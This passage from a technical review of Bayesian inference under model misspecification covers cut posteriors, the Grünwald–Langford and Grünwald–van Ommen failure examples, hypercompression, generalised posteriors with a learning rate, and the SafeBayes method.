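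None of these experiments had a reliable way to choose the strength. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some labelled data for testing, is noisy when there are few labels. Bishop and Lasserre suggest choosing the strength that maximizes the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. But that probability covers the inputs as well as the outcomes, so a poor model of the inputs can distort the choice.

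### Cutting the feedback from a suspect part

The discriminative posterior is closely related to a broader method for models built from several parts, or modules. Suppose that data z depend on a parameter φ through a module that the analyst trusts, while data w depend on φ and a further parameter η through a module that the analyst doubts. The ordinary posterior is

p(φ, η | z, w) = p(φ | z, w) p(η | φ, w)

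and in the first factor the doubtful module influences φ:

p(φ | z, w) ∝ p(φ) p(z | φ) p(w | φ), where p(w | φ) = ∫ p(w | φ, η) p(η | φ) dη

Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, review methods that delete this last term, p(w | φ), which they call feedback. The result is the cut posterior:

p_cut(φ, η | z, w) = p(φ | z) p(η | φ, w)

The trusted data alone now determine φ, and the remaining uncertainty about φ still carries over to η. If the trusted module is p(y | x, θ) and the doubtful module is p(x | θ), which has no parameters of its own, the cut posterior is exactly the discriminative posterior. But cutting normally assumes that the trusted module is right, and the discriminative posterior does not require this.

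Nott and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 100 groups of ten measurements each. The model assumes that the group means are normal around zero, but one group's mean is set to 10, about seven standard deviations from zero. The ordinary posterior pulls this mean towards zero and can count part of the resulting gap as measurement noise, which distorts its estimate of the noise in that group. The cut posterior estimates the noise only from the scatter within groups, which doesn't depend on the group means. Its estimates were more accurate over 100 simulated data sets.

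Cutting also discards information. Suppose there are ten trusted readings of φ and 1,000 doubtful ones, all with variance 1, and the doubtful readings have an unknown bias b. Using only the trusted readings gives a mean squared error of 0.1. Pooling all of them gives a smaller error if |b| is below about 0.32 and a larger one otherwise. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) finds more generally that cutting is more accurate when the doubtful module is grossly wrong, but that it is unclear which posterior to use when the module is only mildly wrong.

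Semi-modular inference raises the doubtful likelihood to a power γ between 0 and 1 when learning about φ. Setting γ = 0 gives the cut posterior, and γ = 1 gives the ordinary one. If b = 0.3 in the example, the error is 0.100 with the cut, 0.089 with full pooling and 0.048 with the best γ. The best γ is about 0.011, so each doubtful reading counts roughly a hundredth as much as a trusted one. But the best γ depends on b, which the analyst does not know.

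Nott and colleagues call the choice of γ an open question. Common approaches check whether the modules conflict or estimate how well each γ predicts new data. Another approach is to average the cut and ordinary posteriors with suitable weights, which is more accurate than using either alone under certain large-sample conditions. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) extends partial cutting to models with many modules, where each variable's own distribution is a separate module and another part describes how the variables depend on each other.

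These guarantees concern the accuracy of parameter estimates. Nott and colleagues also note that cut posteriors computed in two stages do not generally have the right width, so the intervals still need correcting after cutting.

### Repeated observations and changed class frequencies

A posterior that leaves out how the inputs arise also cannot be used for some kinds of prediction. *Generative vs. Discriminative Modeling Under the Lens of Uncertainty Quantification* (Argouarc'h, Desbouvries and colleagues, 2024) compares generative and discriminative ways of building a predictive distribution. In its generative approach, the analyst models the inputs given the outcome, p(x | y, θ), and separately states a prior π(y) for the case to be predicted.

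Suppose a patient takes the same test several times, with results x₁, …, xₘ that are independent given the disease. The generative approach simply multiplies:

p(y | x₁, …, xₘ, θ) ∝ π(y) ∏ p(xⱼ | y, θ)

The discriminative approach has to divide out the prior that each prediction already includes:

p(y | x₁, …, xₘ, θ) ∝ ∏ p(y | xⱼ, θ) / p(y | θ)ᵐ⁻¹

The denominator contains the overall frequency of each outcome, which a conditional model does not supply. In the earlier yes-or-no test, 10% of patients have the disease, and one positive result gives a probability of one third. Two independent positive results give 0.69. Multiplying the two predictions without the denominator would give 0.20, so a second positive result would wrongly lower the probability of disease. An analyst can estimate the denominator by averaging the predictions over a representative sample of patients, but that requires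 information from outside the conditional model. The generative calculation is also wrong if the second result merely repeats the first, as in the copied-input example, because the probability should then remain one third.

The approaches also differ when the outcome is more or less common among new cases than in the training data. Discriminative predictions still reflect the training frequencies, and Argouarc'h and colleagues stress that more training data do not correct this. If half the patients at another clinic have the disease, the probability of disease after a positive result there should be 0.82, but a conditional model trained on the original patients still gives one third.

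They compared neural networks of similar size on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, averaging over ten runs. The table gives the percentage of images each approach classified correctly.

| | Digits, discriminative | Digits, generative | Clothing, discriminative | Clothing, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class frequencies in training and test data | 96.3 | 97.5 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
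| Different class frequencies | 95.2 | 97.7 | 70.0 | 84.8 |
| Few labelled images, many unlabelled | 93.5 | 96.9 | 76.2 | 83.7 |

With equal class frequencies and plenty of labels, neither approach was better on both data sets. The generative networks performed much better with changed frequencies and scarce labels, especially on the clothing data set. Their results varied more from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the discriminative networks.

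The test with changed frequencies favours the generative approach, because its prior contains the class frequencies of the test data. A discriminative model can use the same information by multiplying each predicted probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one and then normalising. For the patients at the second clinic, this changes the predicted probability from one third to 0.82, which is correct. Although the paper is about uncertainty, the experiment measured only accuracy, so it does not show which approach gave the better probabilities.

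## When the posterior never settles on the best model

A posterior built from only the conditional likelihood has the right target but may never concentrate on it. In some model families, it keeps nearly all its mass on poor models at every large sample size.

Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that this can happen in a classification problem. The outcome y is 0 or 1, and a classifier c guesses it from the input x. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so they turn each classifier into a set of conditional distributions by adding an error rate θ:

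p(y | x, c, θ) = 1 − θ if c(x) = y, and θ if c(x) ≠ y

This family assumes that a classifier is equally likely to be wrong at every input. For a given classifier, the θ with the smallest KL divergence is its true error rate μ. The expected log loss is then the binary entropy

H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂ (1 − μ)

in bits, because the logarithms have base 2. H rises with μ up to ½, so if the best classifier is right more often than not, it also has the lowest log loss. An analyst who wants few errors and an analyst who wants low log loss should therefore end up with the same classifier.

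### One good classifier and infinitely many worse ones

In the construction, the input is an endless list of yes-or-no features x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and classifier cⱼ simply reports feature xⱼ. Suppose that c₀ is wrong 20% of the time and every other classifier 30% of the time. Each case arises as follows:

- A fair coin determines y.
- x₀ equals y with probability 0.8.
- With probability 0.6 the case is hard, and each of x₁, x₂, … is a separate fair coin toss.
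- Otherwise the case is easy, and x₁, x₂, … all equal y.

The bad classifiers are right on every easy case and guess on the hard ones, so their error rate is 0.3. The prior gives the k-th bad classifier a probability of roughly 1/k, reduced slightly so that the total is finite. The good classifier can have any share of the prior below 1, even 99%.

### Why a bad classifier wins

Suppose 1,000 cases include 600 hard ones, and c₀ is wrong on 200. The first step of the proof is to find a bad classifier that makes no errors. Each bad classifier gets all 600 hard cases right with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, but the list is infinite, so some of them do. The first one is typically around number 2⁶⁰⁰ on the list.

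The data have probability 1 under this lucky classifier, c*, with θ = 0, and about 2⁻⁷²² under c₀ with θ = 0.2. The prior probability of c* is lower than that of c₀ because c* is so far down the list, but only by a factor of about 2⁶¹⁸. The posterior therefore favours c* by about 100 bits, or odds of roughly 10³⁰ to 1.

The final stage shows that more data do not help. If the bad classifiers have error rate μ′, a fraction 2μ′ of the cases are hard. A classifier with a perfect record then has a prior probability about 2μ′ bits lower per case, but a likelihood H(μ) bits higher per case. Whenever 2μ′ is less than H(μ), the lucky classifier's lead grows in proportion to the number of cases, m. For large m, the chance of an exception is at most 3 exp(−2√m).

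The classifier c* has a perfect record only by luck, and it gets 30% of new cases wrong. By the time those errors appear, another classifier further down the list has a perfect record on the longer sample. Van Ommen notes that most of the posterior probability keeps moving from one bad model to another and never settles on the best one.

The problem itself is not too hard to learn. Grünwald and Langford show that another rule finds the best classifier from the same data and prior. It chooses the classifier with the smallest value of

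training error + √[(ln 1/P(c) + ln m) / 2m]

where P(c) is the prior probability. After the 1,000 cases, c* has a training error of 0 but a penalty of 0.47. If c₀ has a prior probability of ½, its total is 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26, so the rule chooses c₀.

### The size of the failure

This argument also applies to predicting with the single most probable classifier, and to a common form of the minimum description length method, which chooses the classifier that gives the shortest encoding of classifier and data together. Either method's error rate can be anything up to H(μ)/2. The excess over the best classifier's error rate is largest at μ = 0.2, where H(μ)/2 is about 0.36 and the excess is about 0.16.

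Averaging over the posterior could in principle do better, because the mistakes of different classifiers might cancel out. Grünwald and Langford therefore changed the design so that the bad classifiers make some of their mistakes together. With μ = 0.2, all classifiers, including c₀, now guess on the 40% of cases that are hard. On the easy cases c₀ is always right, while the bad classifiers all give the same answer, which is wrong just under 10% of the time, so averaging them cannot correct these errors. Grünwald and Langford proved an excess of about 0.059 for this design, although they suspect that 0.16 is possible here too. The 2004 conference version, *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, had stated the larger figure for the average as well. In the 2007 paper, they thank Marcus Hutter for finding an error in an earlier version of the theorem.

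In the long run, the averaged forecast's share of wrong guesses also cannot exceed H(μ), the best classifier's log loss per case. Whenever the forecast leads to a wrong guess, it gave the true outcome a probability of at most ½, so its log loss on that case is at least one bit, and its long-run log loss per case cannot exceed H(μ).

| Error rate of the best classifier | Most probable classifier: proved possible, up to | Posterior average: proved possible, up to | Posterior average: upper limit |
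|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.081 |
| 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.078 | 0.286 |
| 0.20 | 0.361 | 0.259 | 0.722 |

In the last row the limit is above ½, so it does not even exclude doing worse than guessing.

### Linear regression with half the points on the line

Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in a more ordinary setting, linear regression with normal errors. The analyst considers models that use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50, and puts standard priors on p, the coefficients and the error variance. Every model assumes that the error variance is the same whatever the values of the inputs.

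The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and only the first four matter:

y = 0.1 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + error

In the correct-model runs, the error variance is 1/40 everywhere. In the wrong-model runs, each observation independently has a 50% chance of having all its inputs and y exactly 0, and otherwise comes from the equation above with an error variance of 1/20. The average error variance is therefore still 1/40, and in both cases the closest member of the family has the four true coefficients and a variance of 1/40. This member is also the best for squared error, because low log loss corresponds to low squared error in this family.

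The points at zero lie exactly on the true regression line, so they look harmless. The table compares standard Bayesian results over 30 runs.

| | Correct-model runs | Wrong-model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Close to the best possible | About three times the best possible until about 100 observations |
| Most probable number of inputs | Settles on the right number | Far too large, with a slow recovery |
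| Own estimate of squared error | Reliable | Much too optimistic |
| Effect of allowing 100 inputs instead of 50 | Almost none | Recovery takes much more data |

To measure overconfidence, Grünwald and van Ommen divided the actual expected squared error by the squared error that the predictive distribution implied. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are reliable, and a higher ratio means they are overconfident. Half the observations in the wrong-model runs carry almost no information about the coefficients, so a good method should need about twice as much data there as in the correct-model runs, but standard Bayes needed far more.

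A version with a single input and polynomial curves shows that the easy points make the result worse. The true curve is flat at zero, so points at (0, 0) lie exactly on it. With 100 observations, about half of them at (0, 0), the posterior mean wiggled far from zero. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), standard Bayes performed very well.

The assumption of constant variance helps explain this. Every curve that passes through zero fits the easy points perfectly, so those points favour members with a very small error variance. But a member with a small variance fits the noisy points badly unless its curve follows them closely, which takes many terms. A complicated curve that follows the 50 noisy points therefore gains likelihood on all 100 points.

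### How firm the regression result is

Grünwald and van Ommen stress that these are experiments, not a proof. A computer can handle only finitely many inputs, and in every such case the posterior eventually recovered. Because recovery was slower with 100 inputs, they infer that with infinitely many the posterior would never reach the best member.

The available theory fits this pattern. According to van Ommen, a 2013 theorem of De Blasi and Walker guarantees eventual concentration if, for every radius, finitely many Hellinger balls of that radius cover the family. The theorem applies to the experiments with finitely many inputs but not to those with infinitely many. Because the condition is only sufficient, the posterior might still concentrate in the infinite case. If the model is correct, infinitely many inputs cause no such difficulty.

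The failure also appeared when Grünwald and van Ommen used a single model with all 50 inputs instead of averaging over model sizes, and it persisted with uniform inputs, other basis functions and most other priors. A prior based on the recommendations of Raftery and colleagues worked when half the points were at zero but failed when the share was somewhat higher. Fixing the error variance well above its best value also helped. Selecting the number of inputs by cross-validation, AIC or BIC gave poor results too, so the problem is not limited to Bayesian methods.

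### An average of poor members can beat the best one

Both failures depend on the gap between the members of a family and their averages. Grünwald and Langford give an example with three classifiers, each outputting its own feature. In each case, one classifier chosen at random is right. The other two output the result of the same fair coin toss, so they are either both right or both wrong.

Each classifier has an error rate of 1/3 and a log loss of at least H(1/3), or 0.92 bits. An equal-weight average of the three with θ = 0 has zero log loss when all three are right, which happens half the time. Otherwise only one is right, so the average gives the true outcome a probability of 1/3 and its loss is 1.58 bits. Its expected loss is therefore 0.79 bits, which is lower than any single classifier can achieve. But the average predicts whatever the majority predicts, so it is wrong half the time,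 more often than any single classifier.

Whether averaging can reduce the log loss depends on the expected likelihood ratio from Kleijn and van der Vaart's conditions. Suppose an analyst mixes a small share ε of another member θ into the best member θ*. The KL divergence from the truth then changes by approximately

−ε × (E*[p(y | θ) / p(y | θ*)] − 1)

The mixture is closer to the truth if the expected ratio is above 1. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some mixture of members is closer to the truth than the best member, and benign if none is. A convex family contains all its own mixtures, so its misspecification is always benign.

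Misspecification of the normal model with variance fixed at 1 is bad if the data have variance 4, because a mixture of normals with different means can match the larger spread, and benign if the data have variance 1/4, because mixing only adds spread. The posterior settles on the right mean in both cases. Bad misspecification is necessary for the posterior to stay away from the best member, but not sufficient. The family must also be rich enough for many different poor members to keep fitting the data well.

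The regression family is not convex. Averaging two sets of coefficients gives another set of coefficients, but a posterior average mixes probability distributions, and a mixture of two normal distributions with different centres is not normal. The mixture's variance also depends on the inputs. Where all the inputs are zero, the members with high posterior probability give nearly the same forecast, so the averaged forecast is narrow. Elsewhere their forecasts differ more, and the averaged forecast is wider. The average can therefore approximate the changing variance of the real data, which no single member can do.

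This illustration uses round numbers instead of the experiment's own. The best member has variance 0.025 everywhere. The averaged forecast is normal, with variance 0.0025 at the easy points and 0.025 elsewhere. Away from zero, the squared distance between its centre and the true line averages 0.05. Log losses are in nats, and some are negative because a density can exceed 1.

| | Best member | Averaged forecast |
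|---|---|---|
| Log loss at the easy points | −0.93 | −2.08 |
| Log loss at the other points | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Average log loss | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| Average squared error | 0.025 | 0.050 |

The average gains slightly more at the easy points than it loses elsewhere, so it has the lower log loss, but its squared error is twice as large. Van Ommen found the same pattern in the polynomial version after 50 observations. The forecast's variance at zero was much smaller than the best member's, and its mean was wrong away from zero.

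### Barron's bound

A result that goes back to Andrew Barron seems to rule out such failures. Take a family whose members can be listed, and let θ* be the best one. The predictive distribution forecasts each outcome from the earlier observations, and by the chain rule of probability the product of its forecasts is

p̄(D) = Σ p(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ), summed over θ

This sum is at least as large as its term for θ*. Taking minus the logarithm gives

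total log loss of the average ≤ total log loss of θ* + log 1/p(θ*)

The inequality holds for every data set, whether or not the model is correct. If the parameters are continuous, the last term is typically about (k/2) ln n plus a constant, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains θ*. In the regression experiment k is 6, so after 100 observations (k/2) ln n is about 14 nats.

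Taking expectations and dividing by n turns this into a statement about KL divergence. Let p̄ᵢ₋₁ be the predictive distribution after i − 1 observations. Then

(1/n) Σ E[KL(p*, p̄ᵢ₋₁) − KL(p*, θ*)] ≤ a term of order (log n)/n

On average over time, the forecasts are therefore almost as close to the truth as the best member, or closer. This means the posterior can't usually sit near a single poor member, because the terms in the sum would then usually be positive and too large for the bound. But it can be spread over several poor members, each far from the truth, as long as their average is close to it. The average may lie outside the family, so it can be closer to the truth than the best member, which makes the terms negative. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that with independent data and enough prior probability near θ*, the posterior can fail to concentrate only by spreading in this way.

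The same argument applies to the classification example, with the lucky classifier c* in place of θ*. With a uniform prior on the error rate, the average loses at most about 630 bits over the 1,000 cases, while c₀ with θ = 0.2 loses 722. The bad classifiers agree on easy cases, and the average gives the right answer a probability near 1. On hard cases they disagree, and if they split about evenly, the average loses about one bit. Its forecasts therefore distinguish easy cases from hard ones, unlike those of c₀.

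The bound thus guarantees low log loss for the averaged forecast, so an analyst who needs only that can use standard Bayes. The bound does not guarantee accurate parameters, few classification errors or low squared error. Low log loss implies low squared error for a single member of the regression family, but not for an average that lies outside the family.

### Hypercompression

Grünwald and van Ommen use the term "hypercompression" for cases where the averaged forecast has a lower total log loss on the observed data than the best member. The name comes from information theory, where total log loss is the length of the encoded data. The averaged forecast therefore compresses the data more than the code that would be optimal if the best member were true.

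If the model is correct, the average p̄ is unlikely to beat the true member by more than a small margin. Suppose the data D come from member θ. The expectation of p̄(D)/p(D | θ) is then at most 1, because p(D | θ) cancels and p̄ sums or integrates to 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this ratio is at least eᴷ is at most e⁻ᴷ, which bounds the probability that the average beats the true member by K nats or more. The same bound holds if θ is drawn from the prior.

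In one of the wrong-model regression runs, the averaged forecast was ahead of the best member by more than 30 nats after about 90 observations. Under the analyst's model and prior, such a lead has a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The gains came at the points at zero, where the averaged forecast was much better than the best member. At the other points it was sometimes a little worse. This pattern changed abruptly at around 100 observations.

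Hypercompression is therefore strong evidence against the model, but an analyst with real data can't check for it directly, because the best member of the family is known only in a simulation. Comparing p̄(D) with the likelihood of the member that fits the observed data best would never show hypercompression, since p̄(D) is an average of likelihoods and can't exceed the largest of them. Grünwald and van Ommen instead compare the averaged forecast with forecasts from inside the family. Their SafeBayesian method is based on this comparison. It gives the likelihood less weight and performed far better on the same data.

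Van Ommen also leaves open whether bad misspecification can occur without hypercompression. If it can, the absence of hypercompression would not show that the posterior is near the best member.

### How artificial the examples are

Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that their classification problem is unlikely to arise in practice. It needs infinitely many features that are independent on hard cases, and a prior that declines slowly along the list of classifiers. If the k-th classifier has a prior probability of about 1/k² instead of 1/k, the limit on the error rate falls from H(μ)/2 to H(μ)/4. The argument then fails for μ = 0.2 but still holds for μ = 0.01, where the error rate can double.

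The failure is temporary when there are finitely many classifiers. Grünwald and Langford find that Bayesian prediction does worse than the alternative rule while the number of cases is below the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers, which is about 20 for a million classifiers. The failure also cannot occur if the set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly the set can fit arbitrary labels.

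The posterior can fail even when the model is only slightly wrong. For any positive number, however small, there is a version of the problem in which the best member's KL divergence from the truth equals that number and the posterior still fails. In another version, c₀ is the best possible classifier, and the family is wrong only in assuming that c₀'s error rate is the same at every input. The failure does require some misspecification, because Doob's theorem rules it out in a countable family that contains the truth.

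A Bayesian might object to how the construction turns classifiers into probabilities. Grünwald and Langford described the problem to three Bayesians, who all said they would use the same conversion. Three people are weak evidence, and Grünwald and Langford concede that analysts have mostly applied this conversion to classifiers with continuous outputs. For decision trees, which classify by a series of questions, Bayesians usually allow a different error rate at the end of each branch. This avoids the misspecification but makes the model family much larger, which may require much more data.

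Making the family convex does not always solve the problem either. Van Ommen notes that for regression, the analyst would have to allow the errors to follow any mixture of normal distributions, which is impractical. For classification, the posterior should then converge, but possibly to a mixture that makes more errors than its members, as in the three-classifier example.

The regression example is closer to ordinary practice, since analysts routinely assume constant variance when the variance is not constant. But Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen", and anyone who plotted the data would notice that half the points coincide. When Grünwald and van Ommen gave the easy points a small variance, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale. The design is an extreme case of a common fault, so the size of its effects is a poor guide to what happens with typical data.

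Evidence from real data is limited. Grünwald and van Ommen cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide, who fitted regressions with trigonometric curves to daily maximum temperatures in Seattle and to air pollution measurements from London. The variance appeared to change with the input in both data sets, and standard Bayes overfitted. These examples suggest that the problem can occur outside simulations, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

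## The learning rate and the SafeBayesian method

The simplest repair for a posterior that fails to settle is to give the data less weight. A generalised posterior does this by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

p(θ | D, η) ∝ p(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)^η

The learning rate η is the power that the first five axioms for the discriminative posterior left open. Setting η = 1 gives standard Bayes, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Very large values concentrate the posterior around the maximum likelihood estimate. The learning rate changes only the weight each member of the family gets. To predict, the analyst still averages the members' distributions p(y | x, θ), without raising them to the power η.

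From 1990 onwards, several researchers independently proposed such posteriors, and in 2011 and 2012 Peter Grünwald suggested them as a remedy for misspecification. A more general version replaces the likelihood with exp(−η × loss), where the loss need not come from a probability model.

### The posterior as the solution of an optimisation problem

A likelihood raised to a power is generally not a likelihood, so the usual argument for Bayes' rule does not cover it. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer a justification that does. The analyst wants to learn which θ has the smallest expected loss ℓ, and that question makes sense whether or not any member of the family is true. A belief about this θ is a distribution q over the parameter values, and the analyst chooses q to minimise

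E_q[ℓ(θ, D)] + KL(q, prior)

The first term is the average loss on the data when θ comes from q. The second penalises q for moving away from the prior. Writing out the KL divergence turns the sum into

KL(q, q̂) − log ∫ p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, D)) dθ, where q̂(θ) ∝ p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, D))

Only the first part depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero at q = q̂. If ℓ is the log loss, q̂ is the ordinary posterior.

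The coin with possible biases 0.4 and 0.8 landed heads, heads, tails, heads. Putting all belief on 0.8 gives a loss of 2.28 and a divergence of 0.69, for a total of 2.97. Keeping the prior gives a loss of 2.77 and no divergence. The posterior puts 8/11 on 0.8 and has a total of 2.65, the lowest of any distribution.

The penalty is the KL divergence because updating should be coherent, meaning that updating on two batches of data in turn should give the same result as updating on all the data at once. Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of divergences, only the KL divergence guarantees this.

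The learning rate enters as a weight on the loss. A loss such as |θ − y| needs a weight because its scale is arbitrary. For the log loss, however, Bissiri and colleagues regard the formula as fully specified with a weight of 1, even if the family only stands in for an unknown truth. Their account therefore explains what a generalised posterior means but gives no reason to prefer η = 0.4 to η = 1. Jewson adds that the account persuades only those who accept this sum as the right measure of a belief, and that it does not guarantee meaningful uncertainty.

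### The normal linear model

In linear regression with normal errors, the generalised posterior has a closed form. Let X be the matrix of inputs and y the vector of outcomes. Given the error variance σ², suppose the prior for the coefficients β is normal with mean β₀ and covariance σ²Σ₀. The generalised posterior for β is then normal with

mean β̄ = Σ (Σ₀⁻¹β₀ + ηXᵀy) and covariance σ²Σ, where Σ = (Σ₀⁻¹ + ηXᵀX)⁻¹

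If σ² has an inverse gamma prior with parameters a₀ and b₀, its posterior is inverse gamma with parameters

a = a₀ + ηn/2 and b = b₀ + (η/2) ‖y − Xβ̄‖² + ½ (β̄ − β₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(β̄ − β₀)

The 2017 journal article by Grünwald and van Ommen omits the last term of b, but a 2018 revision of their technical report has the correct formula. In all these expressions, η multiplies every sum over the data, so n observations count as ηn.

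With β₀ = 0 and Σ₀ equal to the identity matrix, β̄ is the vector that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + (1/η) Σ βⱼ²

This is ridge regression with a penalty of 1/η, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated, it multiplies each coefficient's least-squares estimate by ηs/(1 + ηs), where s is the sum of squares of the corresponding input. Lowering η from 1 to 0.1 reduces this factor only from 0.99 to 0.91 if s = 100, but from 0.50 to 0.09 if s = 1. A lower learning rate therefore mainly shrinks the coefficients about which the data contain little information.

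The equivalence holds for the coefficients but not for the error variance. In the exponent of the normal likelihood, η simply multiplies 1/σ², but the likelihood also contains the factor σ⁻ⁿ, which becomes σ^(−ηn) when the likelihood is raised to the power η. An analyst who keeps η = 1 and tightens the prior instead can get the same fitted curve but a different estimate of how accurate it is.

### Why a small learning rate restores concentration

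For a small enough η, Grünwald and van Ommen show, the generalised posterior is also an ordinary posterior from a different family, and that family contains the truth. Let p* be the true distribution and θ* the best member of the original family. For each θ, define a reweighted distribution

r(x, y | θ) = p*(x, y) × [p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ*)]^η

At θ = θ* the bracket equals 1, so this member of the new family is the truth itself. For any other θ, the total probability under r is

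E*[(p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ*))^η]

This is the expectation from Kleijn and van der Vaart's conditions, with the likelihood ratio raised to a power. If it is at most 1 for every θ, each r can be treated as a probability distribution, with any missing probability assigned to an extra outcome that never occurs.

If the analyst applies Bayes' rule to the new family with a learning rate of 1, the factors p*(xᵢ, yᵢ) and p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ*) cancel when the posterior is normalised, because they are the same for every θ. This leaves p(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)^η, the generalised posterior for the original family. The analyst can therefore compute it without knowing p* or θ*.

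The new family contains the true distribution, so the usual theorems about correct models apply to it. No average of its members can improve on the true distribution, so the posterior can no longer stay spread over members that each predict poorly but whose average predicts well.

For example, suppose a coin's real bias is 0.6 and the analyst allows only 0.2 and 0.8. The value 0.8 is closer to the truth, and its reweighted version is the true coin for every η. The table shows the reweighted version of 0.2.

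| Learning rate η | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

With η = 1 the total is far above 1, so the argument fails. With η = ln 1.5/ln 4 ≈ 0.29, the value 0.2 becomes a coin with bias 0.4. The generalised posterior for the values 0.2 and 0.8 is then identical to the ordinary posterior for 0.4 and 0.6, a family that contains the truth.

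The largest η that satisfies the condition is the critical learning rate, and it depends on the true distribution. For this two-valued family, the critical rate is 1 if the real bias is 0.8, 0.29 if the bias is 0.6, and 0.03 if the bias is 0.51. No positive rate works for a fair coin, because the two members predict it equally well. For the normal family with variance 1 and data with variance 4, the critical rate is 1/4. For a convex family, η = 1 always satisfies the condition.

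When the model has only two members, the posterior concentrates on the better one at any positive learning rate, unless they tie. The learning rate matters more when the model has infinitely many members, some of which fit well by luck. In the classification problem from the previous section, the critical rate is about 0.39. After 1,000 cases, the lucky classifier's likelihood was about 722 bits higher than the good classifier's, while its prior probability was about 618 bits lower. With η = 1/4, the likelihood advantage shrinks to about 180 bits, so the good classifier has a much higher posterior probability.

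The price is slower learning. The KL divergence from the truth to a reweighted member is

η × [KL(p*, θ) − KL(p*, θ*)]

so the members keep their order, but the differences between them shrink in proportion to η. For the coin with bias 0.6, a learning rate of 0.29 takes about 3.4 times as many tosses to reach the same typical odds. More generally, a convergence rate of order (log n)/n becomes (log n)/(ηn). The best choice is therefore usually close to the critical rate and slightly below it.

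### The SafeBayes algorithm

Since the critical rate depends on the unknown truth, the analyst has to find a suitable rate from the data. Grünwald, in *The Safe Bayesian*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the generalised posterior from the earlier ones.
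3. Score the next outcome by the average log loss of a parameter drawn from that posterior, E_θ[−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)].
4. Add up the scores and choose the rate with the lowest total, or the largest such rate if there is a tie.

The third step averages the log loss over parameters drawn from the posterior, whereas ordinary Bayesian practice is to average the forecasts first and then take the log loss, −log E_θ[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]. By Jensen's inequality, the first loss is never lower than the second. The two are close only if the parameters with most of the posterior weight give the outcome nearly the same probability. Grünwald calls the expected total difference the mixability gap.

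The earlier round-number example, a regression with half the points at zero, shows how large the difference can be. The averaged forecast had variance 0.0025 at zero and 0.025 elsewhere. If each member of the average has variance 0.0025 everywhere, the remaining 0.0225 away from zero must come from differences between their means. The log losses below are in nats.

| | Easy points | Other points | Average |
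|---|---|---|---|
| Best member of the family | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 |
| Averaged forecast | −2.08 | 1.07 | −0.50 |
| Member drawn from the posterior | −2.08 | 22.4 | 10.2 |
| Member with the average parameters | −2.08 | 17.9 | 7.9 |

The averaged forecast has a slightly lower loss than the best member. A member drawn from the same posterior has a very high loss, because it combines a wrong curve with a very small error variance. SafeBayes would therefore reject the learning rate that produced this posterior, though it would do well on the ordinary score.

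For the same reason, the analyst cannot learn η in the usual Bayesian way. Empirical Bayes chooses the value with the highest marginal likelihood, which by the chain rule is the value whose averaged forecasts have the lowest total log loss. This criterion favors hypercompression and tends to choose rates close to 1. Giving η a prior does not help either. Grünwald and van Ommen tried both methods in ridge regression, with essentially the same bad results when the model was wrong. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) also warns that Bayesian learning of the rate can fail dramatically if every model under consideration is wrong.

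Grünwald proved that, for independent data, SafeBayes converges nearly as fast as the generalised posterior would if the analyst knew the critical rate. The theorem requires a limit on how much more probability one member of the model can give to an outcome than another. Grünwald calls this requirement a serious restriction, and normal regression does not meet it. The theorem applies to the average of the posteriors computed after 1, 2, …, n observations, whereas most of the later experiments used the final posterior.

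### The in-model variant

The last row of the table corresponds to a second version of SafeBayes, which scores the single member of the family whose parameters equal the posterior mean. Its score therefore cannot benefit from hypercompression either.

In linear regression with a fixed error variance, the average loss of a drawn parameter is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − xβ̄)²/(2σ²) + ½ xΣxᵀ

The in-model version omits the last term, which measures the spread of the drawn predictions and grows as η falls. Choosing η then amounts to minimising the squared errors of successive predictions, much as in cross-validation. With a fixed variance, Grünwald and van Ommen found the in-model version clearly better. Its predictions were good, but it could not be used to judge their accuracy, because the error variance was not estimated from the data. When the model also estimated the variance, neither version was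 better overall.

### Results with points at (0, 0)

Grünwald and van Ommen tested both versions on the regression problem in which all inputs and the outcome are zero for half the observations. They used 25 learning rates between 1 and 1/256. In the polynomial example with 100 observations, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the true flat line, while the standard Bayes curve wiggled.

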